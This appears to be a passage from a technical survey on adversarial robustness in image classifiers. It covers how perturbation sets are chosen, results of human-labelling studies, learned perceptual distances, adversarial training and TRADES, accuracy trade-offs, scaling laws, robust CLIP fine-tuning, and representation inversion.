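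Jacobsen and colleagues give an example with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which almost every pixel is close to black or white. A classifier can first round each pixel to black or white, so that most l-infinity changes of less than half the brightness range have no effect. But someone can also darken and lighten pixels of a 1 until people see a 4, and the two images will still be identical after rounding. There are similar cases with photographs. In one, replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry took an l2 change of 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same picture measured 24.3.

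Tramèr and colleagues tested how often such changes fit inside the limits used for MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes, found a close match, and moved the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image chose the same new label.

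| l-infinity limit (brightness from 0 to 1) | New label, automatic changes | New label, changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

By contrast, everyone agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. The 21% in the table may be a little high. In the earlier paper, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the same overall figure but counted only 14 out of 100 images under the 70% rule.

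The robust models did worse than an undefended one on the images that people had relabelled. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network gave people's new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. At 0.4 the figures were 51% and 16%. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Its label matched people's on 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it also covers changes after which people no longer see the original digit.

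The robust models scored low largely because of how the researchers chose the images, since a model that keeps its answer throughout Δ must disagree with people wherever they change theirs. A more informative result is that people changed their answer on 88% of the images at a limit of 0.4, but these were only 50 digits, edited by someone who was trying to change their class. Limits for photographs are also far smaller, such as 4/255, which is about 0.016 on the same scale. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which models had become robust to large changes.

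A smaller limit does not remove the problem entirely. On digits, even models trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended model. A model trained at 0.2 was more likely than an undefended one to fail to respond to meaningful changes of 0.3 or more. The unwanted invariance in these tests therefore extended beyond Δ, although robustness to attack largely stops at its edge.

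### Robust patterns that people do not use

A model can ignore meaningful changes and still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that are robust and predictive but that people don't use. For example, the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is robust to l-infinity changes of 0.4. This count would help little with handwritten digits in general, but MNIST digits are centred and uniform in size, which strengthens such accidental correlations.

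They make the point precise with a constructed task. One feature is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class. Another is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in the full population. The people who collect the dataset discard unusual examples, and in those that remain the second feature nearly always matches the class. An adversary who can move every feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. Robust training at that limit can therefore produce a model that uses only the second feature and does very well on the dataset, even under attack. Here, unlike in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust model relies on the misleading feature.

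As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose adding more prior knowledge. They trained digit classifiers against an adversary that first rotated and shifted each image slightly and then added the l-infinity change. A model forced to ignore position and tilt should no longer be able to exploit the dataset's tidiness. These models agreed with people more often than robust models trained without the rotations and shifts. When the l-infinity limit was large, however, they still did worse than an undefended network.

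### A wider range of changes

In the 2019 *Distill* exchange, Hendrycks and Gilmer argued that robustness research should look beyond small adversarial changes to many others, including fog, blur, noise and differences in contrast. They pointed out that adversarial training can make a model worse at handling these changes, and in one comparison it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The training had made the model less sensitive to fine and medium-scale patterns but more sensitive to broad, gradual ones, such as those fog produces. In their view, a narrow Δ replaces one set of superficial cues with another. The MIT group agreed that changes that are small in a norm are only a small part of what a model should withstand, and expected a wider set of changes to expose more non-robust features.

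Widening Δ only adds changes that were wrongly left out. Adding fog to a norm ball, for example, does not remove the changes that turn a 3 into a 5. Combining several sets also makes training harder, as Laidlaw and colleagues found when they tested CIFAR-10 networks against four kinds of attack: l-infinity, l2, small spatial distortions and recolouring. A network trained on a randomly chosen attack at each step classified only 0.7% of images correctly under all four. Training on the most damaging attack at each step raised this to 21.4%, but multiplied the training time by the number of attacks. Neither method gave much protection against other kinds of attack.

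### Sets based on a learned distance

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed replacing the list with a single measure of how different two images look. They used LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations of a neural network when it processes each image:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) joins the activations from all the network's layers into one long vector, after rescaling them so that no layer counts for more just because it is larger. The perturbation set contains every image whose distance from the original is at most ε. The attack adds a penalty that starts when the distance exceeds ε and grows with the excess. It cannot simply shrink a change that goes too far, as PGD does, because the set has an irregular shape.

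To check whether LPIPS distance matches human perception, the researchers showed online participants pairs of images for one second each, with a quarter of a second between them, and asked whether they were the same. The pairs covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths. When the distance was computed with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the average for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even distances from a network with random weights predicted people's answers better than the l2 norm did, so part of the agreement comes from the architecture. Because the correlation uses averages over whole attacks, it does not show that the distance is right for each image.

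Networks trained against changes within an LPIPS limit withstood a much wider range of attacks, none of which appeared in training. The table shows the results on 100 ImageNet classes. The five attacks are l-infinity, l2, JPEG distortion, spatial distortion and recolouring. An image counts as a success only if the network withstands all five attacks on it.

| Training | Unaltered images | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
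|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against l-infinity changes | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against l2 changes | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against LPIPS changes, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Against LPIPS changes, distance from the network itself | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

When AlexNet supplied the distance, the network did better than the l2-trained one on the five attacks and lost no accuracy on unaltered images. But the last column shows that the full LPIPS attack still defeated the networks on nearly every image. Training had used a faster, weaker version of that attack. The designer had specified a better set of changes, but training did not make the networks ignore all of them.

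### Using a model of perception to define the prior

A learned distance makes the argument partly circular, because the measure of which images look alike now comes from another network, which may itself rely on patterns that people cannot see. AlexNet, for example, was trained for accuracy in the ordinary way. The argument is even more circular when the network under training supplies its own distance. If that network responds strongly to an invisible pattern, it assigns a large distance to changes in the pattern. Those changes may then fall outside Δ, in which case training does not stop the network from responding to them.

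Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people. A perfect distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so anyone who had it could classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class. An imperfect distance can still be useful, but its errors become part of the prior.

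Those errors can be large when someone searches for them. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested distances on sets of three images, for which people had judged which of two pictures was more like a reference picture. DreamSim, a distance fitted to judgements of this kind, matched people's choice 96.2% of the time, but only 0.5% of the time after l-infinity changes of at most 4/255 to the reference picture. Robust training involves the same kind of search, since its inner maximisation looks for changes that the set wrongly allows.

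Croce and colleagues also found that robust training improves the distances. They started with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and trained it further against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. One version's agreement with people rose from 87.2% to 92.3%, and its agreement under attack rose from 0.0% to 81.9%, without training on any human judgements of similarity. The other CLIP networks they tested improved too. This is good evidence for the 2019 proposal, because training with a crude pixel norm moved the representation closer to judgements that people had made independently of any network. It also suggests that a designer could loosen the circle by using a norm to train a robust network, then taking the next perturbation set from that network's distance. Croce and colleagues used their distances to search and filter images, and did not try this second round of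 training.

Low scores on a learned distance still cannot replace asking people. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studies attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes. Capping the change to any single value reduced one attack's median LPIPS, a learned distance, by about 68% on ImageNet. The paper treats this as lower measured distortion and does not conclude that people would miss the changes. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that combine pixel norms with perceptual measures and look more natural than attacks based on norms alone, so a designer can use both.

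Muthukumar and colleagues avoid a model of perception altogether and build the set from the labels in the training data. For an image x, they treat the direction towards any training image x̃ with a different label as unsafe. The threat of a change δ is how far it moves x in the most threatening of these directions:

max over x̃ of [ max(δ·u, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖) ]

where u is the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. A change that goes halfway to a differently labelled image has a threat of at least 1, the usual limit. To keep the calculation manageable on ImageNet, the researchers used 50 representative images from each class. Noise and blur mostly point away from all of these images, so the set can include large amounts of both.

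They compared this measure with DreamSim and the l-infinity norm on common distortions, such as blur, noise and compression, and on differences between pictures from separate classes. With a suitable limit, both their measure and DreamSim allowed most of the distortions and excluded the changes of class. No l-infinity limit could do this. But the changes of class replaced one whole photograph with another. A small edit that swaps a tennis ball for a strawberry leaves most pixels unchanged, so it might score as safe. Muthukumar and colleagues used the measure to evaluate existing robust models and left training with it to others, so its value as a prior is unknown.

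All these sets surround individual training images, but people and networks may also disagree much further away. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to a vast difference in dimension between the "perceptual manifolds" of humans and machines, roughly the sets of inputs that each would place in a class. If that account is right, a better distance measure would improve the prior near the training images but leave most of the disagreement in place.

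## Training the model and counting the cost in accuracy

Once Δ is chosen, training has to find the most damaging change in Δ for every image, and repeat the search each time the network's weights change. This makes training take several times as much computation. The finished network also usually classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than an ordinary one.

### The training loop

Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against all changes with an l2 length of up to 3, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each batch of 256 images, the loop goes as follows:

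1. Add a random change δ to each image, within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which is the direction of change that raises the loss fastest.
3. Move δ a distance of 0.5 in that direction.
4. If δ is now longer than 3, shrink it to a length of 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until δ has moved seven times.
6. Calculate the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjust the network's weights to reduce it.

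Steps 2 to 4 are one step of PGD. With g for the gradient, they amount to

δ ← shrink( δ + 0.5 · g / ‖g‖₂ )

Dividing g by its length makes every step the same size, however steep the loss is. Seven steps of 0.5 add up to 3.5, which is enough to reach the edge of the set from the original image. With an l-infinity limit, the attack uses only the sign of each entry of g, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. It then limits each value's total change to ε.

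The weights stay fixed during the attack, and the loop discards the altered images after each update because a change that causes an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. Step 6 relies on John Danskin's theorem that, when a single change is the worst one, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at that change. The attack's seven steps only approximate the worst change, so the update is approximate too.

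Each update now takes eight gradient calculations instead of one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the ten-step attack common on CIFAR-10 makes an update take nine times as much computation as a regular one. Developers can reduce the computation by using fewer attack steps. The four ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested had been trained against three-step attacks.

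### A dial between the two accuracies

The loop above trains only on attacked images, so a designer who wants better accuracy on unaltered ones has little to adjust except ε. TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates the two aims. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives its objective, which in the notation used here is

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

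Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second, weighted by β, penalises any change of answer within Δ.

Suppose there are two classes, and one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on an unaltered image but 0.6 under attack. Its first term is 0.105 and its second is 0.226. Another model gives the correct class 0.8 in both cases, so its terms are 0.223 and 0. When β is 0, the objective is the same as in ordinary training, and the first model scores better. The two models tie at a β of about 0.52, and the second scores better above that. *SORA* uses a β of 6 on CIFAR-10, as the inventors of TRADES recommend, and Bartoldson and colleagues use 5.

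The second term does not use the label. It penalises the model for changing its answer across Δ, even when that answer is wrong. This makes TRADES a fairly pure example of the 2019 proposal, in which the designer specifies an invariance separately from the labels.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with standard attacks, allows a rough comparison on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. A TRADES network with the same architecture has 84.92% and 53.08%. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower and its robust accuracy about nine points higher, although the two training recipes differ in other ways.

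Small changes to such a setting can have irregular effects. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training on a mixture of attack sizes, with a setting for how often the unaltered image appears. Doubling the weight on unaltered images raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.08% to 92.77%, and its accuracy against attacks of size 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. In a larger WideResNet-28-10, the same change raised clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. Differences this small may be chance. A single robust score also leaves out how well a model handles weaker attacks. The ResNet-18 trained with the original weight got 66.69% at 4/255 and 86.44% at 1/255.

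### How a weak attack flatters a model

When an attack fails on an image, either Δ contains no damaging change or the attack missed it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out that measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true value. The best current practice is to use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Reznik and colleagues report that their ResNet-101 had 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but 42.2% under AutoAttack, while their Swin-L, a large vision transformer, had 63.9% and 62.3%. In a 50-image example from RobustBench's guide, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, a model's robust accuracy falls from 58% under simple PGD to 52% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

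The error in measured robust accuracy can be far larger when a network's gradients are a poor guide to its weaknesses. One defence on RobustBench, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps where an ordinary network's would change smoothly. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, and further attacks with many more attempts reduced that to 7.40%. Four other published defences on RobustBench have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% and robust accuracies below 1.5%.

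MeanSparse, which adds a filtering operation to a network that has already had robust training, ranked first on RobustBench with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its score fell to 73.10% when evaluators replaced the gradient of the added operation with a smoother approximation. RobustBench tries to limit such overestimates by accepting only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation while classifying.

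A weak attack also matters during training. The optimiser can reduce the loss either by making the network depend less on brittle patterns or by making the attack fail to find them, and in the second case the network still depends on them. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks with a fast attack on a learned distance, and the full version of the attack defeated those networks on almost every image. Someone who wants a human prior would count this as a failure even if nobody ever attacked the network.

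### The cost in the 2019 study

Engstrom and colleagues measured robust accuracy with 20 PGD steps of size 0.375. Using 100 steps made little difference. They could not use AutoAttack, which appeared a year later, so the robust scores may be somewhat too high.

| Training and dataset | Unaltered images | Under attack, l2 limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ImageNet | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust, ImageNet | 57.90% | 35.16% |
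| Standard, Restricted ImageNet | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Robust, Restricted ImageNet | 92.39% | 81.91% |

Robust training lowered clean accuracy by 18 points on ImageNet. On Restricted ImageNet it lowered accuracy by just under six points, and the error rate almost quadrupled, from 1.99% to 7.61%. The Restricted ImageNet comparison is better controlled, because both networks had the same architecture, batch size, learning rates and number of passes through the data. The standard ImageNet network was a ready-made one from the PyTorch software library.

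The number of classes probably explains much of the difference between the datasets. Restricted ImageNet puts 118 kinds of dog into one class, while on ImageNet the network has to tell them apart. Distinguishing two similar breeds may depend on fine detail that an attack can easily disturb, so a network that ignores it loses more accuracy on the full task. Engstrom and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet for their main experiments because robust training on all of ImageNet was known to be difficult.

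Recent robust models score much higher. The Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues tested has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The 35.16% robust accuracy was measured under a different limit, and neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so the difference between the two scores doesn't show how much robust training has improved.

### The leading models of 2026

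RobustBench's ImageNet table allows a comparison under the same limit, since all its scores are for l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The software site PyPI has a copy of the table from May 2026.

| ImageNet model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| Robust Swin-L, highest robust score | 78.62% | 59.68% |
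| Robust Swin-L used by Reznik and colleagues | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Ordinary and robust networks combined (MixedNUTS) | 81.48% | 58.50% |

Reznik and colleagues measured their slightly higher figures for the same Swin-L on a sample of 1,000 images. The robust Swin-L classifies more unaltered images correctly than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is a larger and newer network. A network's design strongly affects its robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that small design changes raised robust accuracy, most importantly replacing the step that cuts a picture into patches with a few convolutional layers. The gains were even larger against l1 and l2 attacks, which the training had not used.

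In April 2026, the top network on the list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy. This 1.1-point gap understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the robust network is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

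*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones to measure the loss of accuracy more fairly. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy for robust models whose exact architecture also has a published score under ordinary training.

| Dataset and limit | Average loss of clean accuracy | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 7.9 points | 41 |
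| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 points | 30 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 14.0 points | 10 |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures like CIFAR-10's but sorts them into a hundred classes instead of ten, and the loss in accuracy is nearly twice as large. This fits the pattern in the 2019 study. In the whole collection, only two robust models beat the ordinary models they were matched with, both by 0.4 points or less, and the models in one of those pairs had similar rather than identical architectures.

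These average losses are probably underestimates. Bunzel took the scores for ordinary models from papers and model libraries, and for ImageNet chose networks trained with the original recipes, although better recipes exist. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were also trained on additional data. The average loss on ImageNet is 17.9 points when robust models are compared with the best ordinary model of any design, but that gap also reflects years of progress in architecture and data.

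Combined models such as MixedNUTS reduce the loss in accuracy by pairing a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. This is a good trade-off for security, but pairing the networks is a much less attractive way to supply a human prior, because the ordinary network can bring back the patterns that robust training was meant to remove.

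### Whether the cost is necessary

Tsipras and colleagues proved that on some data no training method can avoid the trade-off. Each input in their toy problem has many weak numbers and one strong number that is right 95% of the time. An adversary who shifts each weak number by 0.08 can make the weak numbers of a +1 input look exactly like those of a −1 input. If the strong number is right, the attacked input is then indistinguishable from an unaltered −1 input whose strong number is wrong.

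Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of their class, while the attacked inputs that resemble them make up 95% of theirs. Any classifier, however complex, has to give both the same answer, so getting the unaltered inputs right means misclassifying attacked inputs that are 19 times as common. If the classifier errs on a share e of all unaltered inputs, it can be right on at most 19e of attacked ones. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 95% allows both to be 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that robust training can look statistically inefficient because it discards features that predict the label.

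The proof depends on an attack that can make members of two classes look the same. Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that this condition doesn't hold for photographs. They measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets and found them too large for attacks of the usual size to make two such images identical.

If images of different classes in a dataset are always more than 2ε apart, giving each input the label of the nearest image in the dataset is both accurate and robust on those images. An attack moves an image by at most ε, so the attacked image is still more than ε from every image of another class, and the nearest image has the right label. The positions of the images in such a dataset therefore don't by themselves force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

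However, the rule needs the labels of the images it has to classify. Given a new photograph, it would copy the label of the known picture with the most similar pixels, which is often a picture of something else. Yang and colleagues therefore showed that a robust and accurate function exists, but left open whether training on a limited number of images can find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that robust classifiers that also work on new images are hard to learn without a great deal of data. Its experiments mostly use networks whose output cannot change by more than their input does, which makes a guaranteed robust accuracy easy to compute.

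Distances between photographs also don't show whether people can still recognise the class of an attacked picture. A picture of a horse can become ambiguous without coming near any other picture in the dataset.

### More data and larger networks

If the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes partly from a shortage of data, more data should improve both, and it does. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the one without additional data has 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one with additional data has 91.10% and 65.87%. Gaining robust accuracy therefore doesn't seem to require giving up a fixed amount of clean accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) mentions other ways of reducing the conflict, such as giving more weight to images the model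 gets wrong, but describes additional unlabelled data as pushing the whole trade-off frontier outward.

Since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, researchers now generate more with other models. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much this can achieve. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

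loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E stays constant. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The best way to divide computing power between a larger network and a larger dataset also depends on the quality of the images. With the poorest images, the best use of ten times as much computation was a network about 5.4 times as large and a dataset 1.9 times as large. With much better images, the best split was more even, at about 3.6 and 2.7 times. Using these results, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robust accuracy with 20% less training computation, then set the record of about 74% with more computation.

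The same formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used. The calculation would run for about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This estimate assumes the methods of 2024, and better algorithms could reduce it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also names computation as the main obstacle to using the method on larger datasets and models.

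Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would also score about 90% on the attacked test set, because the attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that its label no longer fitted. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture showed a horse. The study was small, and the formula's limit is a long extrapolation, so the match between the two figures could be partly luck.

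If the human figure is roughly right, the target for a model that sees as people do is about 90%, not 100%. A model that kept the original label for every change within 8/255 would ignore changes that people notice, as the robust digit classifiers of Tramèr and colleagues did. The best network is still about 16 points below the 90% target and misclassifies pictures that people classify correctly.

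### What robust models gain and lose elsewhere

A network can be judged by how well what it learned transfers to other tasks, as well as by its clean accuracy on the training task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reused robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on twelve other image collections. In some tests they trained only a new final layer, and in others they continued training all the weights. The robust networks often did better on the new tasks, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. Among networks with similar ImageNet accuracy, the more robust ones tended to transfer better, and the most useful amount of robustness varied between collections.

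This is some of the best evidence that the lost accuracy came from patterns useful for only a narrow range of tasks. It agrees with what Li and colleagues found, that non-robust features learned for one task help little with others. However, features that transfer well are not necessarily ones people recognise, since a feature could help with many collections of photographs and still mean nothing to people.

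Results on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures are more mixed. On CIFAR-10, the copy of RobustBench on PyPI lists an ordinary network at 73.46% accuracy across many kinds of degradation, and two networks with robust training and additional data at 82.82% and 88.23%. Fog is an exception. In the guide on Ecosyste.ms, an ordinary network classifies 74.4% of heavily fogged pictures correctly, while three robust networks classify between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. On ImageNet, the average benefit disappears too. A robust WideResNet-50-2 gets 36.09% across all degradations, and an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 39.48%. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that adversarial fine-tuning of ResNet-50 networks helped with changes in structure but not in colour.

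Robust training can also make a network rely more on misleading cues that people easily see. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested twenty adversarially trained models on five datasets and found that they depended more on a picture's background than ordinary models did.

Their theory concerns linear models. Suppose, for example, that an object feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and a background feature equals it 95% of the time. Ordinary least-squares training puts a weight of 1 on the object and 0 on the background. An l2 attack of size ε can lower this model's score by ε times the Euclidean length of its weight vector, which is 1. With weights of ½ and ½, the score is the same whenever the background agrees with the label, but the length is only 0.71, so the attack can lower the score by only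 0.71ε. Once ε is large enough, this smaller reduction outweighs the errors on the 5% of inputs with a misleading background.

For an l-infinity attack, the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so splitting the weight between the two features brings no benefit. If the background feature were twice as large as the object feature, a weight of ½ on it alone would give the same score for half the damage, so training would again favour using the background. Moayeri and colleagues proved the same pattern in their linear setting, where training with l1 or l2 attacks increases reliance on misleading features, but training with l-infinity attacks does so only when those features are larger in scale than the relevant ones.

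Backgrounds are easy to see, so they count as recognisable features, and a pixel norm allows robust training to push a model towards them. A person naming the animal in a picture of a cow ignores the grass. Training a model to resist small pixel changes cannot teach it that preference. A designer has to add it another way, for example by training on pictures of objects against unusual backgrounds.

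### Robust training of image-text models

CLIP matches pictures with captions. It uses one network to turn pictures into vectors and another to turn text into vectors. To classify a picture, a user compares its vector with the vectors of short texts such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest text. This lets CLIP sort pictures into categories for which it never had labelled examples.

Training on captions does not make CLIP robust, even though captions carry much human judgement about what matters in a picture. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), ordinary CLIP averages 62.03% accuracy on 14 datasets, with scores from 15.26% to 96.41%. AutoAttack reduces the average to 0.05% with changes of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit.

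Training CLIP from scratch against attacks would take a great deal of computation, so researchers usually train the finished model's image network a little further on attacked pictures. The main risk is that the model gets worse at recognising categories outside the new training data. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* describes continued training on captioned web images with CLIP's original objective, plus a penalty when the pictures' vectors drift too far. The penalty markedly improved accuracy on unattacked pictures, because without it the attacks distorted the image network.

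Several groups have guided this training with captions instead of category names. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses captions that another model wrote for ImageNet pictures, and tests the result on 16 datasets, including sketches, satellite images and medical scans. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports average robust accuracy about 12% higher at 2/255 and 6.5% higher at 4/255 than methods that use category labels, and a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. A label such as "dog" specifies only the class to preserve under attack, while a caption can also mention the grass, the ball and the colour of the fur. This may explain the difference, although the methods also differ in other ways.

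*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) keeps ImageNet as the training data and reports gains over earlier methods on 15 datasets. Larger image networks did better on both clean and attacked pictures. As with ordinary classifiers, larger networks lose less accuracy to robust training, but they still lose some.

Users of CLIP can also alter the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes versions of CLIP whose image and text networks have both had robust training. They are much more accurate than ordinary CLIP when attacked on 13 image datasets, but they too lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures.

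## Checking the trained model's features by computation

Robust accuracy does not show which features produce a model's answers. A developer can look for them without recruiting human subjects by having an algorithm search for images that affect the trained network in a chosen way. If the network relies on features people recognise, those images should contain recognisable things.

### Reconstructing an image from its representation

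Representation inversion tests whether images that a network represents alike also look alike. Engstrom and colleagues took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and searched for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

where R(x) is the network's representation of x. The search adjusts the pixels by gradient descent, and nothing in the objective rewards a natural-looking result.

With a robust network, the results resembled the target in its main features whichever source the search started from, whereas with a standard network they often still looked like the source. The researchers could also use the robust network to reconstruct pictures from other classes and structured random patterns, even though it had learned only nine groups of animals. Its representation therefore keeps information that its own task does not need.

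A constrained version of the test limits the l2 length of δ and measures how close the search gets to the target's representation. The search came close on the standard network while staying near the source, but on the robust network it came close only once the limit was far larger than the ε used in training. The effect of robust training on the representation therefore extended well beyond Δ. Even under tight limits, where the match was poor, some visible features of the target appeared in the result. A failed search does not prove that no closer match exists.

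Inversion can also blend two pictures. Engstrom and colleagues took points on the straight line between the two pictures' representations and inverted each of them. The resulting images changed plausibly from one picture into the other, whereas averaging the pixels of two photographs shows both at once, like a double exposure.

The main weakness of inversion is that many images share nearly the same representation, and each search finds only one of them. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, showed how much the verdict depends on the search. They minimised

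‖R(x) − R(x₂)‖₂ / ‖R(x₂)‖₂ + λ·P(x)

where P is an extra penalty, or regulariser, and λ sets its strength. Without a penalty, they found the same contrast between standard and robust networks as Engstrom and colleagues. When P discouraged rough, grainy images, even a standard ResNet-50 gave results with some of the target's colour patterns. When P rewarded a large LPIPS distance from the target, a robust ResNet-50 gave images that looked nothing like it.

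That last result counts against Engstrom and colleagues' suggestion that images may need to look similar to have similar representations in a robust network. An ordinary search tends to find a lookalike, but images that look quite different can match the representation just as well. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a penalty, so that differences in the results come from the networks.

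They also tested whether LPIPS could replace human judges. Each search started from random noise, and the judge decided whether the result was closer to the target or to the noise. For a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, people chose the target 99.5% of the time and LPIPS only 53.6%. LPIPS ranked networks in much the same order as people did, but its scores are a poor guide to how often people see the resemblance. Architecture also affected how often people chose the target. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained against the same l2 limit, they did so 96.0% of the time for a ResNet-18 but 38.8% for a VGG16.

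### Visualising single features

Feature visualisation looks at one number in the representation at a time. Starting from an image x₀, the search maximises

R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ

where i picks out one of the 2,048 numbers. For standard networks, Engstrom and colleagues easily found images that made the number large, but most looked meaningless or much like the starting image. For robust networks, the same number produced the same recognisable concept from different starting images, including noise. In the examples they show, the concept also appeared in the test photographs that raised the number most. By stopping the search early, they could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph and keep the rest of its content.

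Earlier researchers had made visualisations of standard networks clearer by adding regularisers, for example by shifting the image randomly during the search or smoothing the result. But the picture then reflects the regulariser as well as the network. Suppose one number responds to both a dog's ear and a faint pixel texture. A penalty on fine texture would remove the texture from the picture and leave the ear, so a viewer would conclude that the network detects only ears, even though it still responds to the texture.

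The same problem affected early work on inversion. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) describes choosing the regulariser's strength for each layer partly by examining the reconstructions. It concludes that even very deep layers of an ordinary network capture visual information. That can be true even though the same representation also fits images that look completely different, because the regulariser helps select the natural-looking one.

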